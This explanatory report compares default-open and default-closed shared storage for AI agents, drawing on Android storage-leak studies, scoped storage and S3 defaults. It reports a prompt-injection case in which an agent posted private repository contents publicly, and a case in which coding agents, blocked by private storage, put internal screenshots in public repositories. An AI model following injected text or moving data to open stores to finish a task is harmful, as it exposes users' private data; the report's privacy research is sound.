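# Default-open and default-closed storage for AI agents

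## What is shared storage for AI agents, and what does its default setting decide?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as calling tools or writing files, to carry out a task. The model receives a request and descriptions of the available tools, then outputs a structured tool call, such as an instruction to open a particular file. A surrounding program, called the harness, executes the call and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines agents in *How we built our multi-agent research system* as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Some agents run on a company's servers. Others, which *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) calls "local agents", run on the user's own computer and work directly on the files there.

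Developers often divide a job among several agents. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) names three situations in which this helps. The first is when a task would fill the context window, the limited amount of text a model can work from at once, with irrelevant material, which can make answers worse. If a customer-support agent looks up an order while diagnosing a technical fault, the order history may add more than 2,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), whereas a separate lookup agent can return a summary of 50 to 100. The second is when agents can search in parallel. The third is when a job requires many tools, because an agent with a few tools for one kind of work picks the right one more reliably than an agent with forty. According to Anthropic, using several agents takes three to ten times as many tokens for the same task, and some teams spent months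 on elaborate arrangements before finding that better instructions to a single agent worked as well.

Agents that divide a job have to share information. If it all goes through a lead agent, each summary loses some detail. A common store avoids this. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the fullest version, "shared state", in which every agent reads from and writes to a database, file system or document without going through a coordinator. In its example, several agents research one question. When the agent reading academic papers records an important researcher's name in the store, the agent covering industry can immediately look into that researcher's company.

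### What agents write, and where

Shared scratch space is any place where one agent can read another's working data. It comes in three main kinds.

The simplest form of shared storage is a workspace folder. In lecture slides from UT Austin, one agent saves its research as "evidence.md" in a handover folder, another reads that file before writing code, and another reviews the changes and writes "findings.md". Agents also keep files for their own use. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes an agent that searches for better prompts and programs and keeps a file of lessons on what worked, what failed and what to try next. When its conversation passes a threshold (90,000 tokens by default), the harness saves the full transcript to disk and gives the model a summary instead. These files become shared storage once a second agent can open the folder.

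A memory store holds records that agents retrieve later, often in another session. Anthropic's research system has its lead agent save the plan to memory because the harness cuts off conversations that exceed 200,000 tokens, and the plan could be lost. When several agents share a store, its contents can include "intermediate reasoning traces and observations" (*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, 2026). Many stores return the records closest in meaning to a query, so an agent can receive a record it did not know existed. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) regard stores that select by similarity alone as especially prone to leaks.

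Stored tool results are the third kind. A database query or a web page may return far more text than the model can usefully hold, so the harness in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) stores large results outside the conversation and leaves a short placeholder. Anthropic recommends a related practice, in which a subagent stores its output in an external system and passes the coordinator only a reference. Nobody edits a raw tool result for later readers, so it contains whatever the tool returned, including fields irrelevant to the task.

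Much of what accumulates in shared storage is by-product: notes, logs, cached files and half-finished results. File names can also reveal information, since anyone who can list a directory can see a folder named after a client, even without permission to open the files. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research on agents, notes that sensitive information can escape through an agent's queries, intermediate results, memory and messages to other agents, as well as its final answer. For the same reason, *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, examines shared memory and messages between agents separately from the output that a user sees.

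### Open and closed defaults

In default-open storage, other agents or programs can read what an agent writes unless someone restricts it. In default-closed storage, only the writer can read it until someone grants access. This is consistent with least privilege, the security principle that each program should have only the access its task needs. A record's scope is the set of agents or users that may read it. Margalit and colleagues distinguish records for one agent, for a team and for a whole customer organization, plus a restricted class with its own rules. The default determines a record's scope when nobody has chosen one. This is likely to be the usual case with agents, since a developer sets up a folder once and the agents then write to it many times without a person looking at each file.

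*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) shows how much this setting can matter. The experiment gave agents with interdependent tasks a store that was either shared or private, with the same interface in both cases. With the model GPT-6 Astra, the agents succeeded jointly in 49 of 50 trials when the store was shared and in none of 50 when it was private. In a second implementation, the counts were 47 and none. The agents wrote to the store in every one of these trials, so making it private only stopped them from reading one another's entries.

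The default determines who can read stored data, but an open store does not guarantee that agents will read one another's data. That also depends heavily on the model and its instructions. With Claude Sonnet 5, agents almost never succeeded jointly even when storage was shared, with no joint successes in 50 trials in one implementation and one in the other. When the experimenters deleted a clause telling agents to check the workspace again before submitting, the number of trials in which GPT-6 Astra's agents reached each other's data fell from 50 to 1.

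Data is exposed when a party that does not need it could read it, and it has leaked once it reaches a party that is not authorized to have it. If a file sits in an open folder for a year and nobody opens it, it is exposed but has not leaked.

Margalit and colleagues state the rule against leaks formally. Let each record *w* carry a scope *s*, let *G* stand for the store's access rules, and let auth(*a*, *s*, *G*) be true when those rules entitle agent *a* to see records of scope *s*. If *r* is the set of records that *a* receives in answer to a query, the retrieval is sound when

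*w* ∈ *r* ⟹ auth(*a*, *s*, *G*)

for every record *w* in the set, and a leak is any violation. Their example is a customer-support agent that retrieves billing notes intended only for finance agents. One consequence is that a store whose rules entitle every agent to everything can never leak to an agent in this sense, however much it exposes. A low count of leaks may mean only that someone drew the scopes generously.

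*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of what agents disclose when they call outside tools, uses a wider test. It counts a violation whenever an agent uses information for an incompatible purpose, sends it to an inappropriate recipient or discloses more than the task requires, even if the agent was allowed to read the information.

### The data in dispute

Which default is better depends on the data. *An Empirical Study on Android for Saving Non-shared Data on Public Storage* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2014) sorts phone app data into three classes that also apply to agents' data. Some data is sensitive, such as a password or a diagnosis. Some is meant to be shared, such as a draft that the next agent has to edit. The rest is data that no other program needs and that its developer considers harmless, which would usually include a cached web page or a log of failed attempts.

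Hardly anyone would leave the password open or lock the draft away from the agent that must edit it. People disagree about data that looks harmless and that no other agent seems to need, since neither opening nor closing it seems to do any harm. Those who would leave it open assume that the people who write software can correctly identify everything sensitive, but Liu and colleagues concluded that app developers could not. Those who would close it assume that no other agent will turn out to want it, but a log of failed attempts, for example, might save another agent from repeating them.

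Agents make the first prediction harder, because they often store data that no person has looked at. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), an agent writes to memory whatever improves its performance, and nothing in that process separates what is safe to share from what is sensitive to a particular user.

It is also unclear whether "sensitive" is a property of data at all. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed that the gathering and spreading of information should fit the norms of the setting in which it happens. Her later statement of the theory, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), describes every flow of information by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information, and transmission principle (the conditions under which the information moves). Changing any one of these can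 make a proper flow improper. In an example from *The Claws in Plain Sight*, a postal address belongs in a delivery order but perhaps not in a request for product support. Nissenbaum does not object to information moving as such, but her theory raises a problem for an open folder. When an agent writes a file there, the sender, subject and type of information are settled, but the recipient is not, and usually neither are the conditions. Nobody can simply list the future recipients, because agents decide what to search for as they go, so the documents an agent will touch are, as *Privacy Conductor* (2026) notes, "not known in advance".

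### Four possible readers

The first possible reader is a well-behaved agent, which can pass data to the wrong person without any attack. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* describes a hypothetical research group whose agent helps one member with crystallography experiments and records the methods and parameters that worked in a shared "playbook". When another member later asks what the group has been doing, the agent summarizes the playbook and reveals a colleague's unpublished line of research.

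A demonstration accompanying *Revisiting the Blackboard for Multi-Agent Safety, Privacy, and Security Studies* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) provides a similar example. Agents arrange meetings for their users by posting messages to a common board. An agent named Charlie asks whom the others are meeting and when. Bob's agent replies with Alice's preferred hours and the buildings where she and Bob have meetings. Charlie is hostile, but the question is polite and on topic, so Bob's agent handles it like any other scheduling message.

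An agent may also read hostile text, for example in a web page or an email, and follow it as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In a case reported in The Next Web's *'GitLost'*, researchers misled an agent on the code-hosting site GitHub into reading a private repository, a store of project files, and posting contents from it in public. The repository was closed, but the agent had permission to read it. A closed default can keep a misled agent out of other agents' files, but it doesn't protect the files that the agent is allowed to open.

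Other users of the same machine or service may also have access to what an agent stores. Two people may have accounts on one computer where an agent leaves its files in a folder both can open. People in an institution may share an assistant, and *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for such assistants, treats memory as a common pool that people in different roles write to and query. The agent may legitimately be working for two users, and what one told it yesterday is in the pool when the other asks a question today.

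Finally, an outsider may reach the store, even without a break-in. In September 2026 the security company Glow published *PixelLeak*, an investigation that found more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages, from developers at over 300 organizations. The developers had asked coding agents to attach screenshots to their work for review. GitHub's image upload works in a web browser but not from the text-based command line that the agents used, so the agents put the images in public repositories, where reviewers and everyone else could see them. Glow sells security products, so the scale it reports should be treated with some caution. But it also reproduced the behavior in its own laboratory, where the agent created a public repository because the project's private one would not display the images to reviewers. When a closed store gets in the way of a task, an agent can respond by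 moving data to a more open one.

### The files under ticket 4471

A hypothetical firm with 4,096 employees runs three AI agents that all write to one folder. The benefits agent handles health insurance, the calendar agent arranges meetings, and the travel agent books trips through an outside booking site. They have filed their work for one employee under ticket number 4471, and none of it includes the employee's name.

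The benefits agent has left the status of a medical pre-authorization (an insurer's decision, before a treatment, on whether to cover it). The calendar agent has left a note that says "no meetings Tuesday mornings", and the travel agent has left a travel record with the employee's home airport and the year they joined the firm. A developer glancing through the folder would probably notice the medical status and pass over the other two files.

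The folder is default-open, and nobody has restricted any of the files, so each agent can read what the other two have written. The travel agent can do this too, even though it exchanges messages with a company outside the firm.

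## What did Android developers store where other apps could read it?

Years before AI agents shared folders, phone app developers had to decide which of their files other apps could read. Android, Google's phone operating system, gives each app a private folder, but it also has a public area that almost any app could read in the early 2010s. Liu and colleagues examined what developers had stored there. They released a preprint in 2014 and published a version with slightly different figures and fewer experiments in 2015.

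### A private folder and a public area

Android runs each app under a separate user account, so it can stop one app from opening another's private folder. Its documentation calls the private folder "internal storage" and the public area "external storage". CommonsWare's developer guide *The Storage Situation* (2014) explains that the second name confused people because external storage could be a removable SD card or part of the phone's built-in memory.

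An app with permission to read the public area could read every file there, whichever app had written it. In early versions of Android, apps could read these files without permission. Liu and colleagues date the read permission to Android 4.1, while CommonsWare says Android began enforcing it in 4.4.

An app needed only two permissions to copy other apps' files and send them elsewhere, one for public storage and one for the internet. Of 34,369 apps that Liu and colleagues had collected, about 85 percent requested access to public storage and about 94 percent requested access to the internet, so an app that copied files this way would have looked like most other apps at installation.

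Android developers did choose between closed and open storage for each kind of file, but several things encouraged them to use open storage. Once a file was there, they could not restrict who read it.

### Why private files went into the public area

One reason developers used shared storage was a shortage of private space. The Android Open Source Project required phones running Android 2.2, released in 2010, to have at least 150 MB of storage for private data and at least 2 GB of shared storage. CommonsWare mentions phones with as little as 70 MB of internal storage. The two areas were separate partitions that ordinary users could not resize, so an app that kept many pictures or sound files had little choice but to put them in shared storage.

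The same rules required manufacturers to format the shared storage as FAT, a simple file system that a computer could read when the user plugged in the phone. FAT does not record which app owns a file, so Android could not protect files in shared storage the way it protected private folders.

Android 3.0 allowed private and public storage to share one partition, and later phones had far more memory, but developers kept using public storage. Liu and colleagues give two reasons. Phones with little memory were still popular in poorer countries, and the two kinds of storage used different programming interfaces, so moving files between them meant changing the app's code. Android set loose permissions on public storage even when it was part of the built-in memory. According to the preprint, Google wanted it to behave like an SD card so that existing apps would keep working.

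Google's advice also contributed to the problem. Its developer guide told developers that for files "not intended for other apps to use" they "should use a private storage directory on the external storage". Liu and colleagues objected that this amounted to asking apps to save private data in a public place. Other apps could read the directory, which was private only in that it belonged to one app and Android deleted it when the user removed that app.

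That criticism is fair but incomplete. A coding standard from SEI, the Software Engineering Institute, quotes a warning from Google's 2013 guide that "there's no security enforced upon files you save to the external storage". The preprint's quotation also omits the examples in the disputed advice, which appear in a copy on DevTut, a tutorial site. They are files "such as graphic textures or sound effects", which have nothing to do with the user. A developer who read the whole guide carefully could have avoided the problem.

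The guidance was easy to misread. The coding standard's example of what not to do saves a credit card number with the same function that Google recommended. Specialists also disagreed about what Android 4.4 allowed. SEI says it isolated apps from one another's space on external storage, but Liu and colleagues report that apps could still read each other's files there.

The advice probably explains only some of what developers did. Liu and colleagues examined apps by hand and found ten that left identifying data in the public area. Three of them, LinkedIn, KakaoTalk and Renren, used the directory that Google recommended, and the other seven made their own folders elsewhere. The habit was also older than the advice. CommonsWare recalls that in Android's early days everyone wrote to the top level of external storage, and that Google only later offered separate directories for each app.

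### Seventeen apps on three phones

For the manual study, Liu and colleagues installed 17 very popular apps for social networking, messaging, and shopping or payment on three Samsung Galaxy S3 phones. Posing as three different users, they registered accounts, added friends and sent messages. Then they searched the public area for data the apps had stored there.

All 17 apps stored some of their own data where other apps could read it. Ten left information that identified the user or the user's contacts. Three more, Line, Vine and WeChat, left unencrypted audio files. Liu and colleagues reported no problem with Facebook, Twitter, Instagram or Skype.

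The count is slightly inconsistent. The researchers list WeChat among the three apps that exposed only audio, but they also report finding the phone number or account number behind a WeChat account in public storage. Including WeChat would raise the count from ten to eleven.

They call all of this leakage, but most of it was exposure, since the study did not look for apps that had read the files. The information turned up in several forms:

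| Where it was | App | What another app could read |
|---|---|---|
| Text file | Viber | The user's real name and phone number |
| Cache file | Alipay | The user's phone number |
| Log | EasyChat | Both phone numbers in each call, with start and end times |
| File name | WhatsApp | The phone numbers of the user's contacts |
| Folder name | Momo, Renren | The user's account number |
| Cached picture | LinkedIn | The user's profile photo |

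Storing someone's name and phone number in a plain text file is hard to defend, but other items were easier to overlook. WhatsApp saved a copy of each contact's profile photo and used the contact's phone number as the file name. A developer who opened the pictures would have seen ordinary portraits, and encrypting them would not have hidden the phone numbers.

LinkedIn's folder contained many cached photos, but the user's own was easy to pick out because it was usually about 30 KB, while the others were about 3 KB. When the researchers submitted one such photo to Google's image search, the results led to the person's identity.

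KakaoTalk, a messaging app, created a folder for each conversation and gave it the same 14-digit name on both people's phones. Someone who finds the same number on two phones can tell that their owners have talked, though the number means nothing by itself. The ticket number 4471 in the three-agent example similarly connects files that do not name anyone.

Much of what the researchers found was a by-product, as is much of what is in agents' folders. An agent may also make up file names as it works, so its developer has even less chance than an app developer to check them in advance.

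### The scan of 1,648 apps

Testing apps by hand is slow, so Liu and colleagues wrote a program to search the code of 1,648 apps from the same three categories. They had picked those categories because the apps in them were likely to handle sensitive data.

The program converted each app into a readable form of its instructions. It then examined each function together with the functions that it called, up to a depth of three. It flagged an app if this code did all of the following:

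- obtained the location of the public area;
- created a file or folder;
- used a name containing a word from a list.

The list included "account", "token" and "history", but also "file", "data", "temp" and "cache". The researchers had compiled it from the apps where they had already found problems.

The program flagged 497 apps, or 30 percent. The preprint, which used a shorter list of words, gives 489. The researchers checked a random 30 of the flagged apps by hand, and 27 did write private data to public storage.

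The hand check confirmed where the apps wrote their data, but the scan did not measure how much of that data would have harmed anyone. The preprint reports only that the 27 apps wrote app-private data in the public area. The published version calls the data "sensitive", in quotation marks, which is how the researchers refer to anything with a suspicious name. If 27 in 30 held for all the flagged apps, about 447 of them, or 27 percent of all the apps scanned, wrote such files. Because the sample was small, the true rate among flagged apps could be anywhere from about 73 to 98 percent.

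Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method produces false alarms and misses files with unremarkable names. They did not try to automate judging whether data is sensitive, because that depends on context and takes a great deal of human effort. According to SEI, a program can detect that an app writes to external storage but cannot feasibly determine whether the app could have kept the data internally.

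Later accounts of the scan sometimes omit these qualifications. In *Android Data Storage Locations and What App Developers Do with It*, Heid, Tefke and colleagues summarize it as showing that about a quarter of the apps leak private data. The scan showed that somewhat more than a quarter of the apps probably wrote files with suspicious names to public storage. Because the apps came from categories chosen for their risk, the figure can't be applied to Android apps as a whole.

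Their own study came closer to measuring sensitivity, because they looked at what the files contained. They ran each of the 1,000 most popular apps of August 2021 for ten minutes and examined what it wrote. Twenty-one apps wrote directly to the top level of public storage, and nine of those wrote sensitive or potentially sensitive information. Eighteen of the 21 could have put the files in their own protected space, and most of these files were caches, logs or extra downloaded content.

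Those numbers are much lower than Liu's, but the two studies measured different things. By 2021 Google had introduced scoped storage, which limits what apps can read in the shared area. About 60 percent of the apps also required a login that the automated test often could not get past. The later study is better evidence that the same kinds of by-product were still ending up in shared storage than of how common this was.

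### From stored files to people

To find out what someone could do with the exposed data, Liu and colleagues built a test app that read selected files from the public area and sent them to a server. In their most thorough experiment, they located WeChat users.

WeChat's "People Nearby" feature showed strangers a user's nickname, region, status message and distance, but not their exact position. The researchers took a phone number or QQ number that an app had left in public storage and used it to look up the owner's WeChat profile. (QQ is another messaging service owned by WeChat's parent company.) They then ran WeChat with a false location and searched the people listed nearby for a matching profile. When they found one, they recorded its distance and repeated the measurement from two more false locations. Each distance puts the person on a circle around the point of measurement, and three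 such circles normally meet in one place.

The method located 17 of 20 participants, who confirmed the results. Some of the estimates were accurate only to a particular residential district.

The experiment had favorable conditions, since all 20 participants had turned on "People Nearby" and the search began on the researchers' own campus. Finding someone whose city was unknown would have meant searching a much larger area, because the feature showed only about 100 people at a time. WeChat was also partly at fault, because anyone who already knew a user's profile could have taken the same measurements. The stored files added the link between a particular phone and a particular profile.

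A second experiment, which appears only in the preprint, identified WhatsApp contacts by name. The researchers obtained the contacts' phone numbers from file names that WhatsApp had left in public storage, then used the numbers to collect the contacts' profile photos. Other apps on the same phone had left the user's email address or social network account number, which the researchers used to find the user's public list of friends, with their names and photos. People often use the same portrait on several services, so a simple image comparison was enough to match contacts to friends. The contacts could be identified this way without having installed the test app or agreed to take part. On one participant's phone, the test app collected 50 contacts. The researchers report 29 matches, all of which the participant confirmed as correct.

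The preprint also describes how to infer that two people had been chatting on KakaoTalk by comparing folder names on their phones. The test app would have to be on both phones. Liu and colleagues showed a matching pair of folders but did not measure how often the method would work.

### Misjudged items and combined items

Liu and colleagues claim that developers misjudge how sensitive individual pieces of data are, because most developers are not experts in security or privacy. They also claim that data from several apps can become sensitive when combined, so a problem would remain even if every developer judged every item correctly.

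Training, or a better tool for checking files, could reduce the number of items developers misjudge. Neither would do much about data that becomes sensitive when combined with other data, because a developer does not know what other apps will store on the same phone or what is available online. Keeping all private data in closed storage addresses both problems.

The evidence that developers misjudged what to store publicly is stronger. The researchers found public files containing a name and phone number in apps with hundreds of millions of users, and the problem with such files is clear without a second source.

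The experiments do not isolate the effect of combining harmless data very well. The researchers present the WeChat attack as one that exploits data that is not obviously sensitive, but it can start from the user's phone number, which their own classification counts as obviously sensitive. The WhatsApp experiment also relies on phone numbers. A careful developer who considered each item separately could have withheld these numbers and blocked much of the attack. The KakaoTalk folder name and the LinkedIn photo are much better examples of harmless items, but the evidence for them is a pair of folders and an image search. The Android work establishes that such combinations are possible but provides little evidence of how common they are.

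### A hidden file that passed on phone identifiers

Liu and colleagues had to write their own hostile app. Five years later, *50 Ways to Leak Your Data* (Reardon, Feal and colleagues, 2019) reported published apps already taking protected data from public storage.

Some Android apps stored the phone's IMEI, a number that identifies an individual phone. The IMEI is useful for tracking people because it is very difficult to change, and Android requires an app to have a permission before reading it. Baidu, a large Chinese internet company, and Salmonads, which offers analytics and ways to earn money from apps, both supply code that other developers build into their apps. When an app with this code had the permission, the code saved the IMEI in a hidden file on the SD card. The same code in an app without the permission then read the IMEI from that file and sent it to the company.

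Reardon and colleagues ran 88,113 apps from the US version of Google's app store on phones that recorded which files each app opened and what it sent over the internet. A program simulated a user's taps for ten minutes. The team then looked for apps that sent protected data they had no permission to read. Eight such apps sent the phone's IMEI to Baidu, and five sent it to Salmonads.

To confirm that the hidden file was the source, the researchers changed its contents. *Baidu and Salmonads Saving IMEI on the Filesystem*, a post from AppCensus, where some of the researchers work, describes one such test. They wrote "your imei" in the file in place of the number, and Hong Kong Disneyland's official app sent those words to Baidu.

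A search of all the collected apps found the same code in 159 of them, 153 with Baidu's and six with Salmonads'. Of these, 133 Baidu apps and one Salmonads app had permission to read the IMEI directly, so they didn't need the file, and only they could have written the IMEI to it. The other 25 lacked that permission, so of these two routes to the IMEI, they had only the file. The 20 Baidu apps among them had at least 700 million installations.

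These were leaks, not just exposure. Any other app could also have read the number if its developer had worked out how, because Salmonads did not encrypt its file and Baidu encrypted its file with a fixed key written into the code.

Misjudgment is an unlikely explanation here. Reardon and colleagues accept that some of the workarounds they found may have been unintentional, but they struggle to think of an innocent reason for code to read protected data and then store it for other apps. But the developers who added Baidu's maps to their apps may not have known that the file existed.

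The team noticed the transmissions partly by luck. They had assumed that Android's permissions worked and, as Reardon and colleagues later admitted, were looking for errors in their own software at the time. Baidu's encryption key, read backward, contains a date in December 2012, so AppCensus infers that the method had been in use since then.

An open store can therefore undo restrictions set elsewhere. In the example of ticket 4471, the firm might allow the benefits agent, but not the travel agent, to look up medical information. If the benefits agent then writes a copy to the open store, the travel agent can read it despite that rule, even if neither agent is malicious.

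Photos can include the coordinates of where they were taken. The same study found that the photo-printing app Shutterfly, which had no permission to read the phone's location, extracted coordinates from users' photos and sent them to its server. Reardon and colleagues acknowledge that the company may not have intended to get around the permission. Moving private data out of the public area would not have prevented this, because the coordinates were inside photos, which people do want to share.

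### What the studies can say about developers' judgment

Neither research team interviewed developers. Liu and colleagues write that developers thought the exposed data was non-sensitive, but they inferred this from where the files were stored. Some developers may instead have been short of space, or have reused code from an older app without thinking about sensitivity. Some of the files may also have come from another company's library.

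The researchers reported the problems to the companies concerned, and Alipay had fixed its app by the time of the preprint. That looks more like an oversight than a decision the company was prepared to defend, although this is only one case. The four apps that had no problems also show that developers could avoid them.

Whether developers misjudged a file or never thought about it affects what might help. If they wrongly decided it was harmless, asking them to label every file would probably produce many wrong labels. If they never thought about it, a well-timed question might be enough. The Android findings fit both explanations, but they are good evidence about outcomes. Developers had to pick out the sensitive data themselves and had practical reasons to use the open area, and ten of 17 leading apps exposed information that identified people.

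Liu and colleagues' preferred remedy, changing Android itself, does not depend on which account is right. They first suggest that developers keep all private data in internal storage, but they doubt that millions of developers would do so soon, and some phones still lacked the space. They instead propose adding a component to Android that keeps a list of which app owns each folder in the public area, much like an access-control list. Android would then stop an app from opening another app's folder, even if the app had permission to read public storage. Music and other truly public folders would stay open.

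Folders that already existed would be harder to handle, since Android had never recorded which app owned them. The proposed component would guess the owner from the folder's name, for example by matching the folder "viber" to the app whose internal name is "com.viber.voip". If no name matched, it would block access and let the user decide. Liu and colleagues do not report testing the design, so they give no figures for how many apps it would have broken or how often it would have interrupted people with questions.

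## What happened when platforms closed the default?

In 2019, five years after Liu and colleagues' preprint, Google began closing Android's public area. With scoped storage, introduced in Android 10, the system tracks which app owns a file and normally keeps other apps out. Liu and colleagues had proposed a similar remedy. Three research teams have since measured the change's effects or looked for ways around it.

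### How scoped storage works

Android now redirects file operations in the public area to one system component, MediaProvider. As Lei, Tuncay and colleagues explain in *ScopeVerif* (2025), MediaProvider can allow an operation, refuse it or return a redacted copy of the file. For instance, an app without permission to see photo locations receives a photo without its coordinates, the kind of data Shutterfly's app had extracted.

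What an app needs depends on the kind of file and who created it:

| File | What an app needs to read it |
|---|---|
| In the app's own folder | Nothing |
| In another app's own folder | No permission is enough |
| In a shared folder, created by the app itself | Nothing |
| Another app's photo, video or music in a shared folder | A permission from the user |
| Another app's document in a shared folder | The user must select the file in a system window |

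Developers therefore no longer have to recognize that a file is sensitive in order to protect it. By default, other apps can't read a log in the app's own folder or a text file that the app leaves in the user's downloads. But if an app kept pictures in a shared folder under names that contain phone numbers, as WhatsApp's did, other apps with permission to read photos could still collect the numbers.

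### From optional to compulsory

Google planned to apply scoped storage to every app on Android 10. According to Android Central's *What is Scoped Storage in Android?*, developers objected, and a petition asked Google to reconsider. Google then let apps opt out by setting a flag.

Android 11 narrowed this option. Every app declares a target version of Android, the one whose rules its developer has prepared it for. Once an app targets Android 11, the system ignores the flag, according to *Storage updates in Android 11* in Google's Android Developers documentation. Developers could delay this by continuing to target Android 10, but Google's app store regularly raises the minimum target version. Lei and colleagues date full enforcement to Android 12, which they say ignores all opt-out requests.

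The change made work for developers. An app could lose access to its own files if it had saved them outside the permitted folders, so developers had to move those files before targeting Android 11. In Android 10, apps under scoped storage could not open files by file path, as most software does. Android 11 restored this method, partly so that existing media libraries would work. Developers could also use the system file picker, but Android Central describes its programming interface as slow and unpopular. Apps for freeing up space could no longer see other apps' cached files and had to ask the user for consent to clear all caches at once.

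Some apps can't work within these limits. A file manager, for example, has to open files that other apps created. Google added an exception called "All files access", which lets an app read and change everything in the shared folders, and restricted it on Google Play to apps with a valid need.

### Fewer openings for attack, and trackers that stopped working

*PolyScope*, by Lee, Chen and colleagues, estimates how much scoped storage closed. Their program analyzes a phone's access rules to identify the "attack operations" they permit, which are steps a hostile app could use to gain privileges, such as altering a file that a more trusted program will open. In external storage, the team found 54 to 71 percent fewer attack operations after the change. On Google's Pixel 3a, the number fell from 527 under Android 9 to 241 under Android 11. On Samsung's Galaxy S20, it fell from 11,336 to 3,219,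 and then to 1,906 under Android 12.

Lee and colleagues counted the attacks that the rules allowed, whether or not anyone had carried them out. Their count also includes openings for tampering, where a hostile app can write to something that another program reads. The figures show that scoped storage removed a great deal of access, but they do not measure how much it reduced leaks of private data.

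For *Exploring Covert Third-party Identifiers through External Storage in the Android New Era*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran 8,000 apps and recorded which files each one used. They found 17 packages of tracking code, two of them from Baidu, that used external storage to pass an identifying number between apps, as Baidu's code had earlier done with the IMEI. About two in five of the apps opened at least one of the files used for this, but only 3.4 percent of those from Google Play did.

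The main test used Android 9, where the old rules let the tracking code work. The researchers then retested some of the apps on Android 12. When scoped storage was active, none of the 17 packages could use its stored identifier to recognize a phone across apps.

This result is a strong argument for a closed default, since scoped storage blocked these identifiers without anyone having to find them first.

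### Mistakes in the system's own checks

With a closed default, the security of an app's files depends less on its developer's judgment and more on the code that checks each request. A mistake in that code can expose the files of every app on the phone.

Lei and colleagues built a tool to find such mistakes. They turned Google's documentation into eight rules and generated 22,217 tests, then ran a random 505 of them on each of five combinations of phone and system. Every test compares two situations:

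- **Secrecy:** A test app requests a file that does not exist, then makes the same request for another app's real file. If the rule holds, the app gets the same reply both times.
- **Tampering:** The tool reads a file before and after the test app tries to change it. The contents should be the same.
- **Legitimate access:** The tool compares what the app can do with what an administrator account can do. An operation that the rules allow should succeed for both.

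The team found 11 kinds of violation, several of which an attacker could not exploit. Some of the results varied greatly between versions and manufacturers:

| Failed tests out of 505 | Google, Android 12 | Google, Android 13 | Google, Android 14 | Samsung, Android 14 | Huawei, based on Android 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folder picker gave access to another app's folder | 125 | 102 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
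| A hidden file's existence, size or date was visible | 15 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Folder picker refused an app its own files | 0 | 0 | 49 | 41 | 44 |
| All violations | 169 | 141 | 88 | 89 | 90 |

The improvement was larger than the totals suggest, because more than half of the failures on Google's Android 14 came from an undocumented change that stopped apps from using the folder picker to reach their own folders. This change inconvenienced developers but did not expose anyone's data.

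The folder picker is the system window in which a user chooses a folder for an app to open. It used its own copy of the access rules instead of relying on MediaProvider, and that copy contained an error. In Android 12, Google blocked the folder that contains all the apps' folders, but not the folders inside it. Android 13 blocked the next level down, but still not the folders of individual apps. Some file managers routinely used this loophole until Google closed it in Android 14.

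Lei and colleagues then found a related fault in Android 14. When the picker refused a request, it opened the last folder the app had used, without checking whether the app was still allowed there. An app that had entered another app's folder before the update could keep creating files in it afterward. Google classed this as a high-severity vulnerability. A system that closes its default also has to cancel the access programs obtained under the old rules.

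The seven failures on the Samsung and Huawei phones had a different cause. Both phones let an app create files in other apps' folders, though not read them. A system update from Google fixed the problem on the Samsung phone, and Huawei acknowledged it.

File names were harder to protect. When an app requested a hidden file, Android returned "permission denied" if the file existed and "no such file" if it did not. Google had fixed this leak in apps' own folders by Android 13, but it remained in the shared folders in Android 14.

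Tracking companies could use these replies to send a number from one app to another. The first app creates some of 20 files with agreed names, and the second reads a 20-digit binary number by checking which ones exist. Neither app needs permission, whereas under the old rules both would have needed the user's consent to use storage. When Lei and colleagues reported this in 2022, Google replied that the system was "working as intended". In 2024, Google accepted a second report as a duplicate of someone else's.

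The problem will be hard to remove while apps share a folder. Two files in one folder can't have the same name, so an app can find out that a file exists by trying to create another with its name. Lei and colleagues recommend giving each app its own folder for shared files and letting the system display them together. The files under ticket 4471 would have the same problem. If the benefits agent named its file after the medical treatment, the travel agent could learn about the treatment by guessing the name, even if it could not open the file.

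### Old apps, broad permissions and photos

The other two studies do not quite fit Lei and colleagues' claim that Android 12 fully enforced the new storage rules. Lee and colleagues counted 18 preinstalled apps that still used the old rules on a Pixel with Android 12, and 44 on a Galaxy S20. Dong and colleagues report that apps targeting Android 10 or lower could still opt out.

Such exceptions can endanger the whole phone. On a OnePlus phone with Android 11, Lee and colleagues found that the manufacturer temporarily stored system updates in a location that apps under the old rules could write to. A hostile app could have replaced an update before the phone installed it. The team estimated that if every app followed the new rules, the number of attack operations would fall by another 12 to 28 percent, and the number of apps able to perform them by 36 to 74 percent. The remaining risk came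 from file managers with broad access.

Broad access also depends on who grants it. In other app stores, Dong and colleagues found job-hunting and medical apps, among others, that had the "All files access" permission even though they weren't file managers. Tracking code in those apps could keep using the identifiers it had stored.

Photos also remain open to many apps. Dong and colleagues built a demonstration app that needed no permission to create a picture and hide an identifier in it. Other apps could then read the identifier with the ordinary permission to view photos. Google marked the researchers' report "Won't Fix". The researchers suspect that a fix would be very difficult, because Android would have to control what apps write into their own pictures or further restrict which apps can read them.

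### Amazon's second lock on cloud storage

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs a storage service called S3, where customers keep files in containers known as buckets. AWS's *Heads-Up* says that these buckets "have always been private by default". Customers could make them public, however, and some did so by mistake. Since April 2023, AWS has blocked public access to every new bucket and turned off its access-control lists. Customers must now remove the block before making a new bucket public. AWS did not change existing buckets. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) adds that buckets created through the AWS website already had these settings, so the change mainly affected those created by software.

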